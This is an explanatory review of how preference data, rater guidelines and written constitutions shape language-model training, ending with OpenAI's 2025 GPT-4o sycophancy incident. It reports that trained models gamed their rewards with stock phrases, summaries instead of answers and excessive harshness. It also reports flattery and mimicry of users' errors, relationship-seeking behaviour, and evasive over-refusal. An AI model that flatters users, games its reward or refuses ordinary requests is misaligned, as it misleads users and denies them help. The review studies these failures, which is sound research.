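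The finished Sparrow broke the rule being tested in 8% of the conversations in which raters tried to make it do so. It did not get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had collected too little data on these rules and that web searches often turned up support for the forbidden answers. They also point out that many raters who supplied preferences had never done the rule task and may have picked rule-breaking responses without knowing it.

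The project also tested whether specific rules lead to better judgments than a general one. Raters judged 1,078 conversations against the specific rules about harm and against a general rule not to say anything harmful. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. The researchers then trained two classifiers on the same conversations and labels, but gave only one of them the text of each rule. That classifier ranked a rule-breaking conversation above a compliant one 85% of the time, against 77% for the other. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

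But specific rules leave gaps. At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule exposed harms that no specific rule covered. Checking single responses against a rule also cannot reveal a pattern across many of them. Sparrow's rules forbade stereotypes, yet its average bias score on ambiguous questions about social groups rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it. A score of 1 means always choosing the stereotype over its opposite. Much of the rise seems to have come from the model answering "I don't know" less often.

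### Constitutional AI: a model applies the principles

Sparrow needed people to judge whether the chatbot had followed each rule. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model judge responses against written principles instead. They wrote 16 principles about harm for each of two training stages, and called the principles a constitution.

The first stage produces examples for supervised fine-tuning:

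1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. The researchers draw a principle at random and ask the model to criticise its answer by that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer to meet the criticism.
4. The second and third steps repeat until there are four revisions.

Anthropic did this for 182,831 prompts, 42,496 of them written by people. It then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts. Like OpenAI's values-targeted dataset, this stage creates new examples instead of selecting them from a pool. Anthropic later also used Claude's constitution as a standard for rewriting.

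The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. For a prompt asking how to steal from a grocery store, the first revision already advised against theft and suggested food banks, and the model's second critique described this answer as perfect. The third critique called for a stronger condemnation, and the fourth said that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the prompt did not mention any. Even so, the first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Preference models trained on human labels gave each successive revision a higher score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked about as well.

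The second stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model chooses between them under a randomly drawn principle. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each answer, which worked much better than recording only the winner. In another version, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its probabilities were then always close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model learned to give extreme responses, so the researchers limited the recorded probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

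The experiment replaced human judgement only for harm. Anthropic trained one preference model on 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, and used it to provide the reward. The helpful model that wrote the first answers had also learned from human labels.

Crowdworkers talked with pairs of models and chose the better response at each turn. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the models trained on machine labels for harmlessness less harmful than the model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The first stage of training alone produced a model that was less helpful and more harmful than the one trained on human labels.

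This comparison favours the constitutional models because the evaluators had new instructions. Anthropic told them to prefer, between equally harmless responses, one that explained its objection over one that evaded the question. The workers who labelled the earlier human data had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. The model trained on their labels learned to give replies such as "I can't answer that", which the evaluators then ranked lower. On a separate measure of absolute harm, that model also became less harmful during training. The result shows that a model can apply written principles well enough to train a harmless assistant, but not that its labels were better than those people would have given under the same instructions.

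Training for too long against the constitutional reward led to reward hacking. The model became too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve. Correcting the same problem with human labels would have required new comparisons.

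The results of using a written standard also depend on the judge applying it. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review of training methods, reports later work suggesting that many of the gains from AI feedback may come from using a much stronger model as the critic. It describes human feedback as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as biased but with little noise, so a flaw in the principles affects the trained model consistently.

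### A checklist for each instruction

DeepMind's rules and Anthropic's principles were the same whatever the user asked. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, instead generate a new list of criteria for each instruction. They used 130,000 instructions from WildChat and models from the open Qwen family:

1. Four small models answer the instruction, which gives a range of better and worse responses.
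2. A 72-billion-parameter model reads the instruction and these responses and lists the ways a response could fail, as yes/no questions. It gives each question a weight from 0 to 100.
3. The model to be trained, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes two new responses.
4. The large model scores each response on each question from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the method takes the average. If a short program can check the answer exactly, the method averages the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score.
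5. The weighted average over all questions gives the response its total score, and the response with the higher total becomes the preferred one in the pair.

In early trials, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers interpreted this as reward hacking and added to every checklist a question about whether the response directly addressed the request, stayed on topic and had a suitable tone.

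One example shows why the method uses both a judge and a program. The instruction was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. One response was a good translation and the other was a jumble of several languages. A program gave both 100, and so did the large model when it graded them without a checklist. With the checklist, the large model gave the good translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

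Viswanathan and colleagues trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which takes a fixed set of preference pairs and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. They call the method reinforcement learning, although the model does not produce new outputs for scoring during training. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with labels from two preference models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist.

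| Source of the labels | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge and programs with checklists | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

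The first three benchmarks measure whether responses meet the requirements in an instruction. The IFEval column gives the strict score for whole prompts, and the FollowBench column gives the share of responses that met every requirement. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use a model to compare answers to general requests, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

Checklists were the only source of labels that did not lower any of these scores, but the paper's title overstates the result. Skywork did better than checklists on both general benchmarks, by more than four points on AlpacaEval. Checklists helped most where the evaluation goes through a list of requirements, and a preference model helped most where the evaluation consists of choosing the better answer. This is the problem of selecting examples and evaluating the model by similar criteria, although a user who states several requirements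 presumably wants the model to meet them all.

The comparison with the judge alone is better evidence about the effect of the question's form, because the same large model graded the responses in both cases with a nearly identical prompt. Checklists raised the FollowBench score from 70.3 to 75.3. Programs account for only part of this gain, since checklists without programs reached 73.8. The checklists also contained information that the plain judge lacked, because the large model had seen several flawed responses when it wrote them. When it wrote checklists from the instruction alone, the score was 72.8.

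Good agreement with human preference did not guarantee good training labels. On RewardBench, which tests how often a scorer picks the response already marked as better, ArmoRM scored 96.9 on ordinary chat and the checklists scored 90.0. On safety, the checklists scored 71.4, against 90.5 for ArmoRM and 93.0 for Skywork. There is no obvious reason for criteria drawn from a user's instruction to include refusing that instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is not meant to replace safety training.

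The method also keeps only the 40% of pairs whose two responses differ most on any one question. The researchers compared this rule with keeping the pairs that differed most in total score. The two rules gave almost the same results on FollowBench and InFoBench when 20% or 40% of the pairs were discarded, and performance fell sharply under both when 90% were discarded. The researchers conclude that some closely matched pairs are useful and that the labels, rather than the selection rule, explain the method's success. The labels probably did matter more, but performance may have fallen because far fewer pairs were left to train on, rather than because closely matched pairs were missing. Training on a random sample of the same size would have separated these two effects.

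Checklists were less useful for a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They raised the FollowBench score of the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 38.8 to 51.7, but supervised fine-tuning on WildChat conversations raised it to 55.8. Scoring also required a lot of computation, taking about four days on eight high-end processors.

### Principles extracted from people's choices

A developer can also derive criteria from preferences. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) look for the list of at most n principles that best lets a language model reproduce a set of human choices. A model reads each preference pair and proposes principles that could explain the choice. The method groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. It then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs and keeps the principles that most often lead to the response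 people picked.

The researchers tested the principles as instructions for labelling and did not train a model on them. On human choices from the AlpacaEval project, GPT-4o did about as well with the extracted principles as without them, because its own judgements already matched those of the raters. In a harder test, the researchers reversed all the labels, so that the worse response counted as preferred. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the labels on its own and 66% with principles extracted from just 65 other pairs. GPT-3.5 could not follow the same principles well enough to do better than chance.

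The method can also reveal preferences that nobody wrote down. The principle of choosing a response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM, a collection of ratings from people in many countries. These rates are modestly above the 50% expected by chance, but the principle applied to about 97% of the pairs. The preference for numbered lists was stronger, at 71.6% in PRISM, but applied to fewer than a fifth of the pairs there.

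Findeis and colleagues warn that such a match does not show why people chose as they did. Several lists may fit the same data equally well, and a short list leaves out much of what influenced the choices.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) addresses this problem by using raters' written reasons. In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and the rater prefers the longer of two polite requests for clarification. A model given only the choice might infer that people want more detail. The rater actually chose the longer reply because the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase "in English", sounded dismissive.

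Bell and colleagues turned such reasons into general principles and added a second source, a survey in which people described how AI should behave. They included the survey because comparisons of ordinary responses rarely involve serious harm. Raters cannot express a view about behaviour that none of the responses shows. Fairness came up in 0.7% of the raters' reasons but 11.5% of the survey answers. The final constitution had five principles from each source.

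In an online study, 51 people compared this constitution with one of the older kind, which the researchers had produced by the inverse method. For their own use, 41 preferred the new constitution and 10 preferred the older one, and the result was almost the same for governing AI in the United States. When another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time, the preference for the new one disappeared. The older list's principles scored slightly higher on average, and the gap on fairness was statistically significant. Bell and colleagues conclude that people judge a constitution as a whole.

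The difference may have come from the survey rather than from the raters' reasons. Only the new constitution drew on the survey, and it included principles about impartiality and harmful information, while the other list was mostly about clarity, structure and detail. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution. The study did not include a version built from the reasons alone, which would have shown what they contributed.

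The researchers also trained a copy of Mistral-7B on each constitution, first to imitate rewritten answers and then on preference pairs labelled by a model. The two copies scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and social bias. The researchers then read both models' answers to 100 prompts designed to provoke harm. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of answers from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% from the other model. They classified the answers themselves and trained only one model per constitution, but the gap is large. As with the automatic selectors, models with similar test scores behaved differently, and here the difference came from the content of the criteria.

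### Who writes the criteria

A method that extracts principles from people's answers still depends on which people answered and who chose the final list. Bell and colleagues call their constitution a candidate that the people affected should discuss and ratify. Bai and colleagues say that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research and that a wider group should redevelop them. Critics object that written criteria only move the value judgement from the raters to the author of the criteria. When a company writes the criteria, a few employees may decide what thousands of raters would otherwise have influenced.

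Some legal scholars therefore argue that authority over the principles belongs in public institutions, not private ones (*Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, 2026). *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a possible process in which a public body would adopt the rules openly, publish them with its reasons and amend them through public procedures. The rules for government uses of AI could come from statutes or agencies, and those for private companies could come from industry codes supervised by a regulator.

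In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for a constitution. Anthropic trained one model on the result and compared it with another trained on the company's own constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the public version as performing equally well or better, but notes that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The public constitution may therefore suit people in a minority no better than Anthropic's does. The participants also had a say but no authority, because Anthropic organised the process.

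The main reply to the objection is that people can read written criteria and dispute them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts a list of principles with the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers, and *Living constitutions* (2026) describes a constitution as something that can be "read, cited, and argued with". Bai and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels. Researchers also shape open preference judgments, though their influence is harder to see. At OpenAI, for example, researchers selected and instructed the InstructGPT labelers.

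This reply is persuasive for a rule such as Sparrow's ban on financial advice, because readers can tell roughly what it forbids and judge whether it should. It is weaker for a principle based on what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say, like one Anthropic used in 2022. Two people could accept that wording and disagree about how it applies in most cases, so much depends on how the feedback model interprets it. To dispute such a principle properly, critics would need to see both its text and the labels the feedback model produced with it.

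## What human comparisons reward, and what guidelines for raters change

A preference pair records which response a person chose but not why. Researchers have to infer what people reward when they have no written rule from thousands of these choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* with 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses.

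### Agreement with the user

GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of being chosen when the others were equal. Using only these features, the regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

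Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response raters chose, though an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose a response. No single feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about six percentage points. In the earlier worked example, where 20% of the pool endorsed a false claim, raters who chose the endorsing response in 56% of mixed pairs would raise that share to 21.9% in one round.

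Agreement's position in this ranking calls for some caution. Its score combines two questions, one about views the user stated and one about views the user implied, because the regression could not separate them reliably, while each other feature's score is based on one question. The two questions also covered preferences, not just beliefs. A response that respected a user's wish for a vegetarian recipe would therefore count as agreement, so although people evidently favour agreement, only some of it is sycophancy.

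### Choosing outputs with a preference model

Sharma and colleagues then tested selection by a preference model, using the one that had helped to train Anthropic's Claude 2. That model had been trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, so it did not reflect human preferences alone. For each prompt, the researchers sampled up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and the preference model picked the best. This method selects responses without training a model on them.

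They measured three kinds of sycophancy. Feedback sycophancy is judging a text more kindly because the user likes it. Answer sycophancy is changing a factual answer to suit the user's belief. Mimicry is repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. Choosing from more responses reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. But feedback sycophancy and mimicry increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Feedback and answer sycophancy increased in an older model trained against a different preference model, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

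Mimicry therefore fell under one method and rose under the other. The two experiments started from different models and used different prompts, so the method may not explain the difference. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which means earlier training must have contributed.

Selection can reduce sycophancy even if people like agreement, because the raters also rewarded truthfulness, and an answer that repeats a user's error is less truthful. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the responses available.

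The researchers also instructed the preference model by inserting a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for an honest answer regardless of the user's own opinions and the assistant agreed. With this exchange, the same preference model consistently chose less sycophantic responses than without it. This is a small but direct test of adding a written criterion to learned preferences, and it required no new labels.

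### Convincing falsehoods

In another experiment, a user stated a misconception, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and asked for a comment. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, although they warn that a few might be true. To get a convincing response for each misconception, they sampled 4,096 responses from a model told to agree with the user and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. The selected responses were therefore more persuasive than a typical wrong answer.

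The Claude 2 preference model chose the falsehood 95% of the time over a correction that gave no explanation. Part of this result probably reflects a preference for detail. When the correction explained the user's error, the model usually chose the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still chose the falsehood 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the false beliefs themselves and had no internet access, so they erred because they failed to spot the falsehood, not because they wanted to hear their own views repeated. A rule to prefer true answers would not have helped much unless they could also look up the facts.

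When the preference model chose from 4,096 responses by the model told to agree, about 75% of its choices on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always prefers the truth still chose sycophantic responses about 25% of the time, apparently because the samples in those cases contained no truthful response.

### Features derived from the data

Sharma and colleagues had to decide in advance which features to ask about, and such a list can miss a taste that nobody expected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derive the features from the preference pairs instead:

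1. An existing model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. The method subtracts one response's list from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, with about four active in any one pair. This restriction encourages each feature to stand for a single recognisable difference.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its values.
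4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

The first three steps don't use people's choices. They show how the responses in a dataset differ, and those differences limit what its raters can express. For example, participants in PRISM and a newer dataset, Community Alignment, were asked to start conversations about their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content.

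Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table lists some of the features they found. The last column shows the change in a response's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
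| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises practical steps | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |
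| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and structured formatting, appeared in all the datasets, but others conflicted. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF, which supports the LIMA researchers' distrust of Reddit votes. Developers often train preference models on a mix of such datasets, so the training data contains contradictory labels for the same behaviour.

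A strong statistical preference can also misrepresent what people want. Three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably does not explain the largest effect in the table. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the users' questions. A preference model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise the subject where it is relevant. Similarly, HH-RLHF raters may only have wanted an answer when one was available, but a model trained on their choices could learn never to admit doubt.

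### Reversing harmful votes

The strongest preference on Chatbot Arena, a dislike of refusals, was also the most harmful. Where this feature was strong, one response had usually refused a toxic request correctly and the other often contained unsafe content, yet users overwhelmingly voted for the unsafe one. They may have voted so differently from the HH-RLHF crowdworkers because visitors to the site bring their own requests and get nothing from a refusal. Movva and colleagues did not find this preference when they ran the inverse method of Findeis and colleagues on the same data.

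To correct the problem, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the pairs where the feature was strongest. They trained a preference model with 3 billion parameters on the altered data and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. The model scored 8.9% when trained on the original votes and 46.2% when trained on the data with 1,000 swaps. Its results on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

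The paper's abstract reports this gain as "+37%", meaning 37 percentage points in a preference model's accuracy. The corrected model was still wrong more than half the time. Movva and colleagues did not train a chatbot with it, so nobody knows how much safer the chatbot would have been, or whether it would also have started refusing harmless requests.

This intervention combines the two ways of choosing, because the researchers applied their own standard to one kind of request and kept the voters' judgement for everything else. The correction also changed the site's ranking of models, which is based on these votes. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the ranking's Elo scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. A developer who trains a model on the original votes and then evaluates it on the same site would see the bias towards compliance as an improvement.

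### PRISM-X: training on people's choices and asking them again

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *PRISM-X* whether people like a model trained on their own choices. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on preferences, and trained it further on preference pairs from the 1,500 participants in PRISM. They used direct preference optimisation, as in the checklist experiments. One version learned from everyone's pooled choices. A second, personalised version also learned a short numerical code for each participant.

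Two years after the original study, 530 of the participants returned. Each talked with both fine-tuned versions, the original model, and a version of the original (or a larger model from the same family) whose prompt contained a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which. When shown one response from each, they chose the personalised version in 31.8% of trials, the pooled version in 28.5%, the original model in 22.0% and the prompted version in 17.7%.

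The order was the same after longer conversations. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the personalised version 5.8 points above the original, the pooled version 4.3 points above it, and the prompted version 3.6 points below it. Most of the improvement came from learning what people in general preferred, and tailoring the model to each person added only about 1.5 points.

The fine-tuned models had learned, among other things, to write more. Compared with the two versions that were not fine-tuned, the two fine-tuned versions wrote first responses that were 71 characters longer on average, and their responses over a whole conversation were 297 characters longer in total. First responses averaged 262 characters from the prompted version, 306 from the original and 355 after fine-tuning, an increase of about 49 over the original. This happened even though the researchers who collected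 PRISM had told the models to stay under 50 words, partly to limit the influence of length.

Each additional 100 characters in a first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25. The pooled version's odds were 1.31 times those of the original, so length could account for most of its advantage. The personalised version's odds were 1.46 times those of the original, so length would leave more of its advantage unexplained. Consistent with this rough calculation, when Kirk and colleagues held length constant in their regressions, the pooled version's advantage shrank sharply, while the personalised version's remained significant.

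They also had GPT-5.4 score the models' responses from 1 to 10 on four traits. The second column shows how much higher the fine-tuned models scored than the others. The third shows how many points a participant's rating rose for each additional point of the trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.88 |
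| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | None detected |

Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences or encouraging an emotional bond. It increased the most but had the weakest effect on ratings of the three rewarded traits. Multiplying the two columns gives rough contributions of 2.2 rating points from specificity, 1.1 from sycophancy and 0.7 from relationship-seeking. More than half of this gain came from concrete, relevant answers, which almost any developer would want. The rest came from traits that may harm users over time, and developers can't tell from a higher rating alone how much of it is due to those traits.

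GPT-5.4 gave consistent scores when it repeated the grading, but this does not show that people would call the same responses sycophantic. The ratings also came from short conversations in a single study, so they cannot show whether participants would still value the flattery after months of use. That question became urgent for OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o in 2025.

### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographic details and self-description. These simulated users judged the models and did not supply training data.

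When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four models in the same overall order as people had. They were much worse at predicting which model each person preferred. Given the transcripts of a participant's conversations, they identified that person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When they held their own conversations instead, this fell to 32.3%. For comparison, the model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of cases.

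The simulated users rewarded length and sycophancy about as strongly as people did. They also had a severe bias of their own toward models listed first. In their own conversations, they ranked the first model listed as best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. Replacing people with a language model would keep the questionable human preferences for length and sycophancy while losing much of the variation between people.

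The conversations also developed differently. With real participants, when either side became more sycophantic, the other tended to do the same in the next turn, whereas with simulated users, the model became less sycophantic after the user became more so. A developer who tested only on simulated users could miss the escalation that occurred with real participants.

### The same raters with guidelines and tools

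None of these studies gave raters more explicit criteria and measured the difference. The closest test is in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large dataset for training preference models. The test concerns labels on comparisons, not examples for a model to imitate.

The same annotators labelled three sets of preference pairs with similar mixtures of tasks, objective questions and controversial ones. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also saw notes in which language models identified the type of task, described how objective and controversial the choice was, listed the qualities a good response should have, and provided a guideline for judging that pair. For the third, they followed a full protocol that also let them use search engines and language models. They had to search when a task involved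 checking facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision.

Liu and colleagues then trained a preference model on each set of labels, starting from the same seed data. The scores are averages over benchmarks that test whether the model picks the better response.

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain over the seed model | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
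| Seed model, no new labels | 71.0 | | |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Attributes and guidelines as well | 72.1 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| Full protocol with search and language models | 74.2 | +3.2 | +2.1 |

The paper measures all three gains against the seed model, so the attributes and guidelines added 0.7 points, not 1.1, to the gain from unaided judgement. Even this difference is uncertain. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a preference model on each of the three sets to check that the sets were comparable, and the models' scores differed by up to 0.6 points.

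The 2.1-point gain in the last row is too large to dismiss in the same way, but it does not show the effect of the criteria alone, because the annotators also had search tools. An annotator with a search engine can discover that a confident answer is false, which the crowdworkers in the misconception experiment could not do. This is especially useful for the several benchmarks that test correctness. A condition with search tools but no guidelines would have separated the two effects.

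Liu and colleagues also checked how often different methods reproduced labels that people had already verified. Unaided people matched 81% of the labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Language models working alone matched 75% and 63%. With human guidance and similar human-labelled examples, the models matched 93% and 84%. The verified labels came from annotators who had followed the protocol, so this comparison favours methods that resemble that protocol.

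People did best with help from language models, but human judgement still mattered a great deal. In a separate experiment, filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the preference model by only 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3.

Clearer standards may also have made people's preferences look more consistent in the dataset than they are. The annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded pairs they could not decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following a guideline for each pair can leave out minority preferences. Specific rules also made DeepMind's Sparrow raters agree more often, but raters can agree because they share a standard that many users would reject.

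### What written criteria leave out

One argument for using human preference is that it is hard to write down what makes a response good. Manning's *Preference Data*, a chapter on training from human feedback, describes people's choices as a proxy for goals that developers cannot state precisely enough to optimise. Someone comparing two condolence letters may know at once which is kinder without being able to give a rule for choosing it.

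On average, Movva and colleagues' list of readable features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned preference model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. The share was 93% on Chatbot Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so the list left out much of what the preference model had learned about the HH-RLHF choices.

It may still be possible to put it into words. Using only 23 questions, Sharma and colleagues predicted choices in the helpfulness part of the same dataset about as well as a large preference model did. GPT-4 answered those questions with the whole conversation in view, whereas Movva and colleagues derived their features from the responses without the prompt. But some of the 23 questions simply asked which response was "better written" or more engaging, so GPT-4 had to recognise those qualities itself.

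PRISM-X compares choices with descriptions in a more practical way. For some participants, GPT-4o turned their past ratings, stated wishes and demographic details into a written profile, which the researchers put in the model's prompt. The prompted versions had an average rating of 59, about the same as the original model, while the version fine-tuned on the ratings averaged 65. This suggests that the choices contained useful information that the profiles lacked. However, the prompted versions gave shorter answers, which explains much of their disadvantage, and a larger model or a better prompt might have used the profiles more effectively.

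Human preference also gives the people who will use a model some influence over it. In PRISM-X, the benefits of fine-tuning lasted across a two-year gap and extended to conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the original study had not included. Participants also found it more acceptable for a model to learn from preferences they had expressed deliberately (rated 74.2 out of 100) than from traits inferred about them (52.5). The influence is uneven, though, because the PRISM participants were disproportionately white, Western and English-speaking.

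Pooling people's choices can also override a minority. Most Community Alignment raters preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A single preference model would favour lists for everyone. The researchers instead adjusted the weight of this feature for each rater, using at most 16 of that person's conversations, and predicted each rater's other choices slightly better. They did not adjust features about politics and values for individual raters, because they considered it riskier to personalise those.

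## Two OpenAI incidents: user votes in 2025 and a personality reward in 2026

ChatGPT users can mark an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025, OpenAI added these votes as a reward when it trained an update to GPT-4o, the model most people got by default. Within days it withdrew the update because the model had become too sycophantic. A year later, the company traced a sharp rise in ChatGPT's use of goblin metaphors to a reward meant to make one of its optional personalities sound nerdy. Both rewards were used in reinforcement learning, but some of the outputs resulting from the nerdy-personality reward also ended up among the examples for supervised fine-tuning.

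### What changed in the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the model. Staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one candidate. Training started with supervised fine-tuning on responses that people or existing models had written. Reinforcement learning followed, using several rewards at once. OpenAI chose these rewards by considering whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed its written standards, and whether users liked them.

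The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory (information about the user from earlier chats) and more recent data. One of the changes was the new reward based on votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company does not explain what the primary reward measured or how much weight each reward had.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.4 lower than a plain one, while users' votes score it 0.6 higher. If votes make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20 lower overall, and training makes flattery rarer. Once votes make up more than 40%, the flattering answer scores higher overall. Two changes that each raise the votes' share by 15 percentage points would look harmless in separate tests, because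 either one alone brings it only to 35%. Together they bring it to 50%, and training makes flattery more common, even though both rewards still give every answer the same score as before.

This fits OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that it already used votes to teach its models, so it is unclear how much of the April reward was new.

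### Favourable tests and overruled doubts

*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers narrowed many versions of the April update down to a few with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The company then gave these to some users in an A/B test, which compares how different groups respond to different versions. Users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and those who had it were more likely to come back the next day.

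OpenAI's A/B tests measured users' votes, their choices between two answers, and their patterns of use. These were partly the same kind of signal that had trained the model, so if users liked flattery, a flattering model would score higher in both training and testing.

OpenAI's expert testers talked with each new model before launch, and some said that this one "felt" slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had to choose between a subjective judgement and good metrics, and it launched the model because of the metrics.

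OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before deployment measured it. Research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, had not yet become part of the launch process, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Because no launch test could show that the model was departing from the Model Spec on sycophancy, the incident is poor evidence about whether a written standard can restrain a reward based on votes.

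### The release and the rollback

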